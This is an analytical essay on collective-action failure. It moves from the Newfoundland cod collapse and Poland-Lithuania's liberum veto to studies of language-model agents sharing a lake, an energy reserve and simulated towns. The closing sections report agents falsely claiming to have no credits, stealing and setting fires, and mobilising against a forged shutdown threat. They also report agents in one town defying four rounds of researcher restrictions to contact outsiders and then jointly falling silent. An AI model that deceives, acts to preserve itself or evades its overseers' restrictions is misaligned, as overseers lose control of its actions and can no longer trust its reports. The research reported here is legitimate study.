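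This was less clearly a failure of collective action. The fishermen were already under the kind of authority Hardin recommended, one able to coerce them all, and it permitted too much fishing. One minister could have halved the quota on his own. But he would have faced angry voters and companies, and each town wanted the cuts to fall somewhere else, so the collective action problem had partly shifted from fishing to politics. The lasting village commons that Ostrom studied mostly relied on monitors who answered to the users, but in this case the fishermen whose catches gave the earliest warning had little influence on the quota.

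Newfoundland's society survived the collapse of its cod fishery. The federal government paid the people who had lost their work, and many crews switched to crab and shrimp. The province's population fell by about a tenth during the 1990s, and some small ports never recovered. If Newfoundland had been an isolated island with nothing but cod to eat, the same quotas might have killed most of its people. Access to outside help and to other sources of food and income helps to explain why few of the many fishery collapses have ruined a society.

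### One deputy's veto

Poland-Lithuania had the opposite problem from the cod fishery, because its central authority could hardly decide anything. In the early seventeenth century it was one of the largest states in Europe. Its nobles, perhaps one person in twelve, elected the king and sent deputies to a parliament called the Sejm, which controlled taxes and the army. The Sejm's custom of seeking unanimous agreement developed into the *liberum veto*, the right of any one deputy to end a session by objecting. This also voided every law the session had already passed, because the Sejm treated them as a single package.

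In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy in the Sejm, the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, objected to extending a session past its legal limit of six weeks, and his colleagues decided they had to go home. Others soon followed his example. The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and about a third of those sessions passed no laws, most of them after 1652. Augustus III, the last king of that period, reigned for thirty years, and only the session of 1736 passed any laws during his reign.

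Under a rule like this, laws can fail even when few deputies are obstructive. If each of 180 deputies independently has a one-in-200 chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 59%. The rule also makes bribery cheap, since someone who wants to stop a law has to win over about 90 of the 180 deputies under majority voting but only one under the veto.

The greatest landowners, the magnates, used poorer deputies to break up sessions that threatened their interests. French, Prussian and Russian envoys paid for vetoes too. Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to protect the Polish constitution, because a neighbour that couldn't raise taxes couldn't raise an army. The Sejm of 1717 had limited the army to about 24,000 men. By 1740 Prussia had about 80,000, though it had far fewer people to tax.

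Fear, rather than bribery, led most of the nobles to keep the veto. They thought a king with a reliable majority would make himself absolute, as kings were doing elsewhere in Europe, and they saw the veto as the guarantee of their freedom. They were weighing deadlock against tyranny, much as Scott Alexander described, and it took them a long time to see that deadlock could lose them their country. There was also something of a free-rider problem. A noble who used the veto to protect his own privileges got the whole benefit, while everyone shared the harm of a weaker state. Abolishing the veto was difficult because, in an ordinary session, anyone could veto the abolition.

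Nobles could get round the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league for a particular purpose, because a Sejm that met under one decided by majority. Reformers did this in 1764 to improve the treasury and the army. Russia responded by sending troops, deporting leading opponents, and in 1768 making the Sejm accept a constitution that preserved the veto under Russian guarantee. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria annexed territory that held about a third of the country's people. A confederated Sejm met again in 1788, voted for an army of 100,000 men, and in 1791 adopted a constitution that ended the veto. A group of magnates then asked Russia to help restore the old liberties. The Russian army invaded in 1792, and two more partitions ended the state by 1795.

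The reforms of 1791 came close to passing Ostrom's kind of test, since people who knew the danger changed their own rules. An invasion then defeated the reforms. Poland-Lithuania might have resisted it if it had reformed a century earlier, before its neighbours grew so strong, and for much of that time the veto hindered reform with little outside effort. Historians still disagree about how far the veto caused the state's weakness and how far it was a symptom of magnates already being more powerful than the king. A fair reading is that collective-action failure made Poland-Lithuania an easy victim, and that its neighbours then chose to destroy it. Its institutions disappeared, but most of its people went on living where they were, under other rulers.

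### Do elites explain most collapses?

The magnates fit a more general theory, that societies fail chiefly because the people at the top gain from an order that harms everyone else. Peter Turchin, a biologist turned historian, argues in *End Times* (2023) that trouble comes when ordinary incomes stagnate and wealth flows upwards. The number of rich people grows but the number of high offices doesn't, so more ambitious people compete for the same positions. Some of those who lose turn against the government, which is often short of money by then. Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that large states have usually rested on domination and become more fragile as their elites take more of the wealth. He adds that many ordinary people were healthier after such a state fell, which supports Tainter's doubt about whether they would have wanted to save it.

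If this theory is right, whether the elites are bad actors depends largely on whether they break the group's rules. The executives of Enron, the American energy company, who looted their own firm and were Jared Diamond's example of a harmful elite, clearly qualify. So does a deputy who sold his veto to a foreign envoy. But elites generally write the rules, and a landowner who pays no tax because the law exempts him has broken no rule. In his case, we would have to ask whether he would rather keep his privilege, even if that led to ruin, or give it up to survive.

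An invented case shows how a state can fall even though its most powerful families would all gain by saving it. A hundred great families each have a tax exemption worth 20 a year. The missing taxes leave the state so weak that it has a 10% chance of falling each year, and its fall would cost each family 1,000. Each family therefore loses an average of 100 a year to keep 20, and all of them would be better off if they all paid. But a family that gave up its exemption alone would lose 20 and lower the danger by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth 1 a year to it, so each family keeps its exemption until the state falls.

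Everyone in this state would prefer to avoid its ruin, including the families, and nobody has broken a rule. If no family could save itself alone, the case passes the four-part test, even though the trouble comes entirely from the elite. Turchin's rivals for office may be in a similar position, since each would do better if they all competed less fiercely but would lose out by stopping alone. Blaming selfish elites therefore doesn't refute an explanation from collective action, because the elites are sometimes the people who failed to act together.

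If we raise the value of each exemption to 150 a year, the families do better under the dangerous order than they would under a safe one. They then oppose reform, and the case fails the condition on preferences. The same is true if they can take their money abroad before the state falls, which is why Jared Diamond's point about insulation matters. The Polish magnates who called in Russia seem to have wanted their old privileges back and not to have expected the end of their country, but some of them kept their estates under the new rulers. That makes the magnates harder to classify than the families in the example or the executives of Enron.

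To decide such a case, a historian would need to know what each group stood to lose and what it believed at the time. Tax rolls and letters sometimes contain this information for European nobles. There are almost no such records for the Maya or the Akkadians, so anyone who blames their elites has to infer motives from the size of their houses. We should be cautious about any claim that elites are the usual cause, although they were clearly one of the causes in Poland-Lithuania.

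None of the cases examined here passes the whole test. The northern cod collapse comes closest in how it happened, and Poland-Lithuania in how much was lost. The sample is small and unusual. Scholars have argued over these cases because each has an interesting cause, and a quieter failure might have left no record.

| Case | What collapsed | Avoidable? | Did all prefer to avoid it? | No bad actor? | Could no member escape alone? |
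|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapa Nui, 1600s | Probably nothing, apart from the forest | Unclear, since the islanders may not have understood the danger | Probably | None known | Probably |
| Rapa Nui, 1860s | Nearly the whole population | Not by the islanders | Not the slave raiders | No, slave raiders | Yes |
| Northern cod, by 1992 | The fishery, but not the society | Probably, with much lower quotas | Nearly all | Mostly, apart from some cheating | Yes for fishermen, but one minister could have cut the quota |
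| Poland-Lithuania, by 1795 | The state, but not the population | Perhaps, with earlier reform | No, some magnates gained from the veto | No, bribed deputies and invading neighbours | Yes |

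## Language-model agents sharing a resource: incentives or shortsightedness

Researchers who build a small society of language-model agents can learn more about why it fails than historians usually can, because they write the rules, record every decision, and can rerun the same group with one thing changed. Since 2024 several teams have given such groups a shared resource, and the agents have often destroyed it. One explanation is that the agents respond to their incentives like Hardin's herdsmen, each taking too much because most of the harm falls on the others. Another is that they plan badly, and would take less out of pure self-interest if they worked out what would happen next month.

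### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If less than 5 tonnes remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most twelve months. The prompt tells each agent that it earns a thousand dollars per tonne of fish and should try to earn as much as possible in the long run.

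The maximum sustainable yield is the largest amount that users can take from a renewing stock each period without shrinking it. For a full lake it is 50 tonnes a month, or 10 for each agent.

Piatti and colleagues also applied the same arithmetic to two other settings, a pasture that shepherds share and a river that factory owners pollute. They tried more than a dozen models, with five runs in each setting. The table lists the only models whose agents ever kept a resource going for the full twelve months, and how many runs they did it in.

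| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen 110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Most of the other models' groups used up the whole resource in the first month. These scores are mainly of historical interest, since developers have long since replaced all the models, but the differences between the columns still matter. GPT-4 Turbo's agents always preserved the fish and never the grass, even though they faced the same trade-off in each setting, so the incentives can't explain the difference. Piatti and colleagues suggested that the lake is easier to reason about because an agent has to track only fish, rather than both sheep and grass.

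### Whether grabbing pays

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, treats GovSim as a digital tragedy of the commons, in which each agent's rational extraction adds up to collective depletion. But extraction on that scale isn't rational under GovSim's numbers. Suppose four of the agents each catch 10 tonnes a month, whatever the fifth does. The fifth could take the other 60 tonnes in the first month, but it would get 120 over the year by keeping to 10 a month.

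Cheating on a small scale doesn't benefit an agent either. If the fifth agent takes 11 tonnes a month instead of 10, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the lake runs out in the sixth month. The cheat ends up with about 63 tonnes. It would gain by emptying the lake in the last month, but the prompt doesn't include that date.

An agent that wants a high long-run income therefore does best to keep to its share as long as the others keep to theirs, but if it expects them to empty the lake at once, it should take as much as it can. Their situation is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that follows its instructions and still takes as much as it can in the first month either doubts the others or hasn't looked ahead.

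### "What if everybody does that?"

Doubt should do more harm when agents can't talk. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for their four most successful models, the share of catches they classed as over-use rose by about 22 percentage points. But the resource lasted only about a month less on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect also varied widely. GPT-4o's groups kept their fish for all twelve months with or without discussion, but their rivers lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without it.

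Piatti and colleagues found a clearer effect when they added one sentence to each agent's memory. The sentence named an amount and warned that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than that. It drew on a test philosophers have used since Kant, which is to judge a rule of conduct by asking what would happen if everybody followed it. With the sentence added, the resource lasted four months longer on average. GPT-4o's groups kept their resource in all 15 runs, up from 8. With Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku, the fish lasted the whole year in every run, whereas before they had always died out in the first month.

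The added sentence changed nobody's payoffs. An agent knowingly overfishing at the others' expense had no new reason to stop, so the improvement suggests that many agents hadn't foreseen that their catches would deplete the stock. But the sentence also did a calculation for the agents, and since they all read the same figure, they could have coordinated on it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) left the sentence out of the later GovSim runs it reports because it would give the agents reasoning they were supposed to produce themselves.

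An agent may be able to calculate a sustainable catch and still not act on it. When researchers asked Llama 3 70B how much each fisherman could catch, in equal shares, without shrinking the stock, it answered correctly in all 150 trials. When they gave it the same facts and asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount 4% of the time. This could reflect poor planning or uncertainty about the four other fishermen in the prompt, who might have been about to take all the fish. A cleaner test would have the agent fish alone. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a failure to predict long-term consequences only as a possible cause.

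Selfish goals can also do damage. In another experiment, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. It had been prompted not to care if the fish ran out. These groups kept their resource in only 5 of 15 runs. But the same prompt described the newcomer as willing to break the rules to make money, so it was a bad actor, and the runs it ruined fail the four-part test.

### Newer models on the lake

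In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models on a harsher version of GovSim's lake. Each agent needs 7 tonnes of fish a round and dies if its catch and savings together fall short. The five agents together need 35 tonnes, well below the 50 that a full lake can replace. Rehm mainly studied groups that could pass laws, but he also ran groups that could only talk, as in the original GovSim. The table shows how the talk-only groups did in five runs of twelve rounds.

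| Model | Runs in which anyone reached the end | Runs in which nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups took more than the lake could replace in every round and emptied it within about three rounds. Mistral Large 3's groups never took too much, so their lake was full at the start of every round, yet on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived. The rest must have starved because they caught less than 7 tonnes. Neither free riding nor doubt explains these deaths, since any of those agents could have saved itself by catching more.

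GPT-5.4 Mini's agents each took an average of 7 tonnes a round, the amount they needed. This may reflect good management or only a habit of taking what one needs. In another version, Rehm let the lake shrink until it could replace at most 32.5 tonnes a round, slightly less than the five agents needed. The agents could just have fed everyone to the end by using the early surplus carefully, but GPT-5.4 Mini's groups lasted eight rounds in every run.

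### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied this balance between need and supply in an experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Four agents running on the same model each manage one user's electricity. By day, each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare, which it can store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, including 3 kWh for uses it can switch off. Each agent is therefore 2.75 kWh short every night, and the four together are 11 kWh short. They can draw the difference from the reserve, do without it, or buy expensive power from the grid.

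The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. If it holds S in the morning, a renewable source adds this much during the day:

r × S × (1 − S/60)

Here r is the renewal rate. The reserve gains most when it is half full, and nothing when it is full or empty. The researchers changed only r, which set the largest possible daily gain at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. At the two lowest values, the agents can't draw 11 kWh a night indefinitely.

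The prompt told each agent to keep its own power supply going throughout the run, while limiting both its use of grid power and switching off. It warned that drawing heavily on the reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone, but it didn't tell the agents to preserve the reserve. They couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that a run lasted 24 rounds. Each model played ten runs at each of the four levels.

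Suppose that at the lowest level (r = 0.611), every agent stores its own surplus and requests whatever else it needs from the reserve. The agents draw little on the first night because their batteries start with 2.5 kWh each. Heavy use also wears down the reserve's capacity, a small effect that the table leaves out.

| Round | Reserve in the morning | Added by day | Drawn at night | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
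| 1 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 38.2 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 35.7 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 24.0 |
| 13 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| 14 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 |

For the first several rounds the reserve loses only about 2 kWh a night. Once it falls well below half full, it also gains less each day, so it shrinks faster and faster. The agents could prevent this by drawing 1.83 kWh less between them each night, because the reserve could then replace everything they took. This cut is less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent, out of the 10 that each one uses.

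### What the agents did

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion with a "reserve gap". Each night they recorded how far the reserve was below the level at which it renews fastest, as a fraction of that level, and they averaged these fractions over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty every night.

| Model | Peak gain 13.75 | Peak gain 11 | Peak gain 10 | Peak gain 9.17 |
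|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

The agents kept the reserve when it could replace what they needed, so they weren't simply greedy. At the lowest level, they drained it to half a kilowatt-hour or less in 29 of the 30 runs. They reached that point on average in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT.

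The agents could do without some of their power, but they seem to have cut back mainly after the reserve ran out. Grok's groups had an empty reserve for about ten rounds, which created a total shortfall of roughly 110 kWh. They took only about 28 kWh from the grid over the whole run, so they must have covered most of the shortfall by switching things off. Going without 1.83 kWh a night from the start would have meant giving up about 44 kWh over all 24 rounds, so their choices were bad for them even within the run.

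All these runs used a low setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. When the researchers repeated the scarcest level with a high setting, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. Grok's hardly changed (0.576 to 0.581), and GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, though that rise could be chance. More reasoning seems to help some agents see the problem, but in some public-goods games, models that reason more have become free riders.

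### Would selfish users have kept the reserve?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what two kinds of ideal user would do under the same rules. They counted each kilowatt-hour of grid power as a loss of 1 and each kilowatt-hour switched off as a loss of 0.5. A planner chooses one policy for all four users to minimise their total losses. Self-interested users each choose the policy that is best for themselves, given what the other three are doing, like the rivals in the fish war. The researchers discounted later losses in both calculations, so a loss ten rounds away counts for 60% of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.95 and 35% at 0.90.

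In all four settings, the planner keeps the reserve at or above the level at which it renews fastest. Whether self-interested users do the same depends on their patience. The table gives their reserve gaps at the two lower levels of patience.

| Discount factor | Peak gain 10 | Peak gain 9.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
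| 0.94, 0.95 or 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.95, purely selfish users keep the reserve without any agreement, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why the language-model agents drained it. The temptation is weaker here than in the fish war, where a rival could always use one more fish. An agent here can draw at most what it lacks that night, so it gains nothing by emptying the reserve before the others do.

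The agents' gaps resemble those of selfish users with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues concluded that the groups behaved "like impatient optimisers" but didn't claim to have measured how any model weighs the future.

### Impatience or habit

Agents that never think about the future would produce much the same reserve gap. If they follow the rule in the worked example, storing their surplus and drawing whatever they still lack, the gap is about 0.58 at the lowest level once wear is included. Grok's gap is 0.576 and the impatient users' is 0.582, so at this level we can't tell whether the agents gave the future too little weight or none.

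A further set of runs helps separate these possibilities. The researchers raised the renewal rate to 0.9 and the group's nightly shortfall to 16.2 kWh, so that need still exceeded the peak gain by a fifth. Restraint brings benefits sooner when the reserve refills faster, so even selfish users with a discount factor of 0.90 would mostly preserve it, with a gap of 0.193. Agents following the simple rule would have a gap of about 0.71. Grok's gap was 0.717, and the other two models' were 0.63. These results fit habit much better than impatience, at least for Grok.

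The set-up encouraged this habit. Each agent saw the reserve's current level, the gain expected that day and its own needs, but no record of earlier rounds, so it couldn't see that the level was falling. To notice the danger, it had to work out what would happen if everyone did the same, by assuming that the other three were as short of power as it was, multiplying 2.75 by four and comparing the result with a gain of about 9. GovSim's agents were given that answer in the extra sentence. The prompt also included an instruction to limit switching off, so an agent that considered each round separately had good reason to draw all the power it lacked.

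Doubt about the others' restraint could also explain the result, since an agent that expected them to drain the reserve would draw all it could while the power lasted. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the outcome a coordination failure, but they use the term for any avoidable harm that results from independent choices. They accept that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews, and failed coordination could each have produced the same pattern.

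Their calculation for selfish users doesn't rule out doubt about the other users as a cause either. It covered only users who contribute, switch off and draw in fixed proportions every round, and it was a search for a single approximate equilibrium. There may be another in which everyone drains the reserve because the others do. Putting one agent in charge of all four users would remove that doubt. If the reserve still ran dry, poor planning would be the more likely explanation.

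Someone who shares Ostrom's view could fairly object that these agents had no means of organising, because they couldn't talk, watch each other or punish anyone. People do badly under such conditions too, as in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's laboratory fishery. So we can learn little from the energy experiment about what the agents would have done if they could have met and agreed a rota. Two of the three models were also small, cheap versions, and more capable ones might have done the multiplication unprompted.

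### Applying the four-part test

GovSim's original lake meets all four conditions when an ordinary group empties it. The agents could have preserved the fish stock and all had the same reason to, none was a bad actor, and none could have protected its own share alone. But they lose only their income. Rehm's version is closer to a real collapse because its agents need the fish to live. There, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents destroyed a lake that could have fed them all, even though they could talk after each catch.

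Those runs may be cases of ruin by collective-action failure alone. But if the agents didn't foresee how their catches would affect the shared resource, a mistaken belief explains the ruin at least as well as free riding or doubt. Mistral Large 3's starving agents don't meet the last condition, because each could have fed itself.

The energy reserve fails that condition too, and its loss wasn't a collapse. An agent that switches off its optional uses needs only 7 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh of its own, so none of them depended on the reserve for essential power. Any one of them could also have saved the reserve for the rest by drawing nothing. If the other three drew 2.75 kWh each, the total would be 8.25 kWh, below the peak gain of 9.17. But the agent that drew nothing would have gained nothing, because it would have gone without the reserve's power from the first night instead of from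 about the fifteenth.

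## Simulated towns whose agents all died

The lake and the energy reserve gave agents one decision to make over and over. Emergence World, a platform that Akkil and colleagues built at the New York company Emergence AI, puts agents in a town with more than 40 places, New York's weather, a daily newspaper and a constitution. Agents do everything through tools, and many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research.

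In the first series, five towns of ten agents each ran for up to 15 days. Every town had the same ten roles, such as engineer and conflict mediator, and the same rules, tools and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but agents had tools for all three. Any agent could propose a new rule, which passed if 70% of the agents supported it. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it.

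| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Public posts | Standard tools that at least three agents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 249 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 281 | 77% |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 360 | 82% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 18 | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 21% |

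All ten agents in the GPT-5-mini town died within seven days, with hardly any crime. Of the simulated towns, it looks most like one that collapsed without anyone doing wrong, but the deaths alone don't show that the agents failed as a group. Each agent may have neglected something it could have done by itself to stay alive. One way to tell is to imagine a sensible agent living among the other nine. If it would have survived, the ten agents failed separately at the same time. If it would have died however sensibly it behaved, the agents needed to act together and didn't.

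### How agents got their energy

The answer depends on how agents got energy. IFLScience reported that they could earn it through harmless activities such as socialising and exploring, which would mean that any agent could easily have looked after itself. The prompt that Akkil and colleagues reproduce has different rules. Each agent had four needs, called knowledge, self-care, influence and energy, and only a lack of energy killed it. Socialising could restore influence, but to restore energy an agent had to go home and pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency. The prompt included a warning in capital letters that the agent would die if its energy reached zero.

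Each agent started with three credits, so at first it could recharge without anyone's help. It could win more in a competition held every few days at a landmark called the Victory Arch. Agents described what they had recently achieved, with evidence such as a blog post or a record of code they had run, and their peers voted on who deserved a grant. An agent could also ask another for a gift, or steal up to 10 credits from an agent nearby.

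A sensible, honest agent could therefore keep itself alive for a while, but not forever. Grants seem to have been the only source of new credits. The ten agents had 30 credits between them, and if nobody voted for any grants, they would all starve once those credits ran out, however careful each agent was.

How long "a while" was depends on the price of a recharge, how long a full charge lasted, and how often the competition took place, none of which the paper gives. In the begging messages it quotes, agents ask for one credit, so a recharge may have cost about that. The table uses that assumed price and two invented lengths of charge.

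| | Charge lasts 1.5 days | Charge lasts 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that never recharges dies after | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| An agent that spends only its own three credits dies after | 6 days | 8 days |
| Further credits it needs to live for 15 days | 6 | 4 |

The agents were all dead within a week, but the date alone doesn't show why they died. If a charge lasted two days, they could have lived longer just by spending what they had. If it lasted a day and a half, they might have spent everything and died waiting for a grant that nobody had voted for.

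A record of when each agent recharged and how many credits it had left when it died would settle the matter. The paper promises logs for each town. An undated version of Akkil and colleagues' public repository lists both the record of tool calls and the paper as "coming soon". The paper has since been published, so the logs may have been too.

### Did they talk themselves to death?

Several writers attributed the quiet town's extinction to too much discussion. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, called the town a "meeting society" whose members starved while politely discussing plans for cooperation. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* also reported that the agents discussed cooperation at length but never did much. A blog post at alphai.cz (2026) used the heading "Talked Themselves to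 Death".

If these accounts were right, the town would be a good example of collective-action failure, because its members would have wanted to cooperate but been unable to get started. But the figures that Akkil and colleagues published don't suggest a town full of meetings. Its agents cast no votes, although there were proposals to vote on (two, according to openclaweco). They could label their relationships, for instance as friends or rivals, but they gave only about one of the 90 labels they could have given. Fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings were visited by three or more agents. The town's early death doesn't explain these low figures, because the Grok town died even sooner and its agents used more than twice as many of the tools.

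None of those figures counts private conversation, so the agents may have talked a lot without result. The town's rate of violations, which Akkil and colleagues give as 0.4% of all actions, provides an indirect check. If that rate counts only the two crimes, the agents took about 500 actions in total, or 50 each, and because talking was an action, they can't have held many long discussions. The rate may also include threats, in which case they took more actions and could have talked more.

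In the company's own account, Akkil and colleagues wrote that the agents "failed to take actions related to survival". In the paper, they describe agents that acted but didn't coordinate. Neither description mentions long debates about cooperation. The story of the talkative town may have come from the prompt, which warned agents that empty talk would make them lose energy faster.

The platform discarded anything an agent wrote outside a tool call, so an agent that wrote a plan as ordinary text would have told nobody and done nothing. If GPT-5-mini often did this, its agents may also have died because they misused the controls, rather than because they failed to cooperate.

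### Ten failures or one

The mixed town is a rough version of the test that puts one agent among different neighbours, because two of its ten agents ran on GPT-5-mini. The published violation rates imply that one of them, Horizon, took only about 200 actions, while the two Claude agents took about 4,000 each. More active neighbours evidently didn't make Horizon active. But the other GPT-5-mini agent, Spark, took about 800, roughly as many as the average Grok agent, so this is weak evidence that the model itself was helpless.

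However, the GPT-5-mini town outlived the Grok town, perhaps by as much as three days. If energy fell at about the same speed in both, some of the GPT-5-mini agents must have recharged at least once. Those agents knew how to stay alive, and may later have run out of credits in a town where nobody was voting for grants.

The most likely explanation is that most of the agents failed separately, and that any that managed their own energy well then needed help from neighbours who weren't doing anything. The town therefore isn't a clear case of ruin caused by a failure of collective action. It would pass the last part of the four-part test only if its agents had used up their credits and had no honest way to get more without the others' votes.

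Even then, the problem would have been easy compared with mending a dyke, because voting for someone's grant takes very little effort and an agent that won a grant could share it. Each agent would presumably have preferred to win the grant itself, so they had a reason to quarrel, but there is no sign that they got that far.

It is also less certain that the agents wanted to survive than it would be for people. The prompt told every agent that its ultimate goal was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", which nominally meets the condition on preferences. But an agent given this instruction may not act as if it wants to live. In the mixed town, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as the only remaining act that preserved "coherence".

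### Crime without extinction

The Grok town seems to have a more obvious explanation, since its agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, by which time they were all dead. The action log that Akkil and colleagues quote shows one agent punching another within hours of the start, and five of the ten had broken the rules by the end of the first day. According to alphai.cz, however, crime was low for two days and then rose sharply.

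Crime alone doesn't explain why the Grok town's agents died. The Gemini town had 683 crimes over 15 days, or about 46 a day, which is almost the same rate as in the Grok town, and all ten Gemini agents survived. The Grok town did have more of its violence early, when agents had few credits. Over the first four dates in the log, an automatic classifier flagged 315 actions there and 131 in the Gemini town. (The classifier overcounts, so only the comparison is useful.) But the Gemini town later had several days with more flagged actions than the Grok town had on its worst day.

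It is also unclear how the violence would have killed anyone. A punch damaged its target, but agents died only when they ran out of energy or lost a vote. Setting fire to a building closed it for four hours, which could have kept an agent from recharging at home, but Antena 3 counted six fires in the Grok town, too few to keep ten agents out of their homes for long. Theft was more dangerous because it took the credits an agent needed to recharge. But it moved credits from victim to thief without destroying them, so even if everybody stole, at least a few agents should have had enough credits to survive.

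A better clue comes from one of the Grok agents, which was also called Mira because every town had the same ten characters. It told the others that it was dying with its energy at 0% and begged for one credit. According to the platform's records, it had about 15 credits at the time and never recharged, so it could have kept itself alive for at least several more days. If others behaved like that, much of the Grok town's failure was also individual, in addition to the harm that members knowingly did to each other for gain.

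Agents in the Claude town, which did best, also begged by falsely claiming to have no credits. Akkil and colleagues checked begging messages against the credit records and found 18 with such false claims in that town, more than in any other, although several were a single claim sent to several neighbours. These agents were free riding on other agents' generosity, but this didn't ruin the town. Claude's agents voluntarily gave each other about 120 credits over the run, four times as many as the town had started with, though the same credit could change hands more than once.

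Claude's agents also organised early, passing twelve measures on the first day, including one that redistributed credits away from inactive agents. We can't tell how much this contributed to their survival, because all ten agents in the Gemini town also survived, despite fewer new rules and a great deal of arson. Agents in both towns kept getting energy, unlike those in the two towns that died out.

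### Eight more towns

Emergence AI later ran a second series with newer models, according to Inc. Russia. Each of seven ten-agent towns ran on a single model: GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, or a DeepSeek, Mistral or Qwen model. An eighth town mixed several models. Most towns ran for 16 days, and the mixed one ran for 21. This time the researchers also staged attacks on the towns to see how the agents would respond.

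The Grok town again ended on the fourth day. All ten agents ran out of energy, and the platform switched them off permanently after 24 hours at zero, so they must have run out by about the third day. The staged attacks began on the fourth day, and only the seven other towns lasted long enough to face them, so the attacks did not contribute to the Grok agents' deaths.

All the agents in two Grok towns have now died, at about the same speed, although the towns ran on different versions of the model. That makes it less likely that bad luck in a single run was the cause. If the second series kept the rules of the first, all ten agents running out within three days is roughly what we would expect if hardly any of them recharged. Agents that differed in how well they managed their credits, or that stole from each other, should have run out at different times. That would again be a set of individual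 failures, but this is a guess without a record of what each agent had left to spend.

The GPT-5.5 town got further than the GPT-5-mini town and was among the seven that faced the attacks. So a town running on an OpenAI model doesn't necessarily starve.

One attack bears directly on whether agents can organise against a danger that threatens all of them. On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo, apparently from the town's administrator, claiming that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. None of the towns checked the claim before acting on it. The Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes, and over the next five days it approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished its central bank. In the DeepSeek town, some agents did investigate and published a correction after two and three-quarter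 hours, but the false version kept circulating. Claude's agents took two days to deny the story publicly.

These agents could act together against a shared threat, and they did so quickly, but the threat didn't exist. Their speed suggests that a public announcement can mobilise a group of agents much as a bell can call villagers to a broken dyke. The announcement is useful only if somebody checks whether the threat is real.

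The Claude Opus 4.8 town went further without any prompting. Its agents studied their own economy, decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and divided up the work. Four real people replied. The researchers tried to stop this, but the agents kept their shared aim through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. When the researchers cut off the contact, the agents jointly took a vow of silence, and messages between them fell by about 81%. It is hard to describe these agents as unable to organise.

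### How far to trust a simulated town

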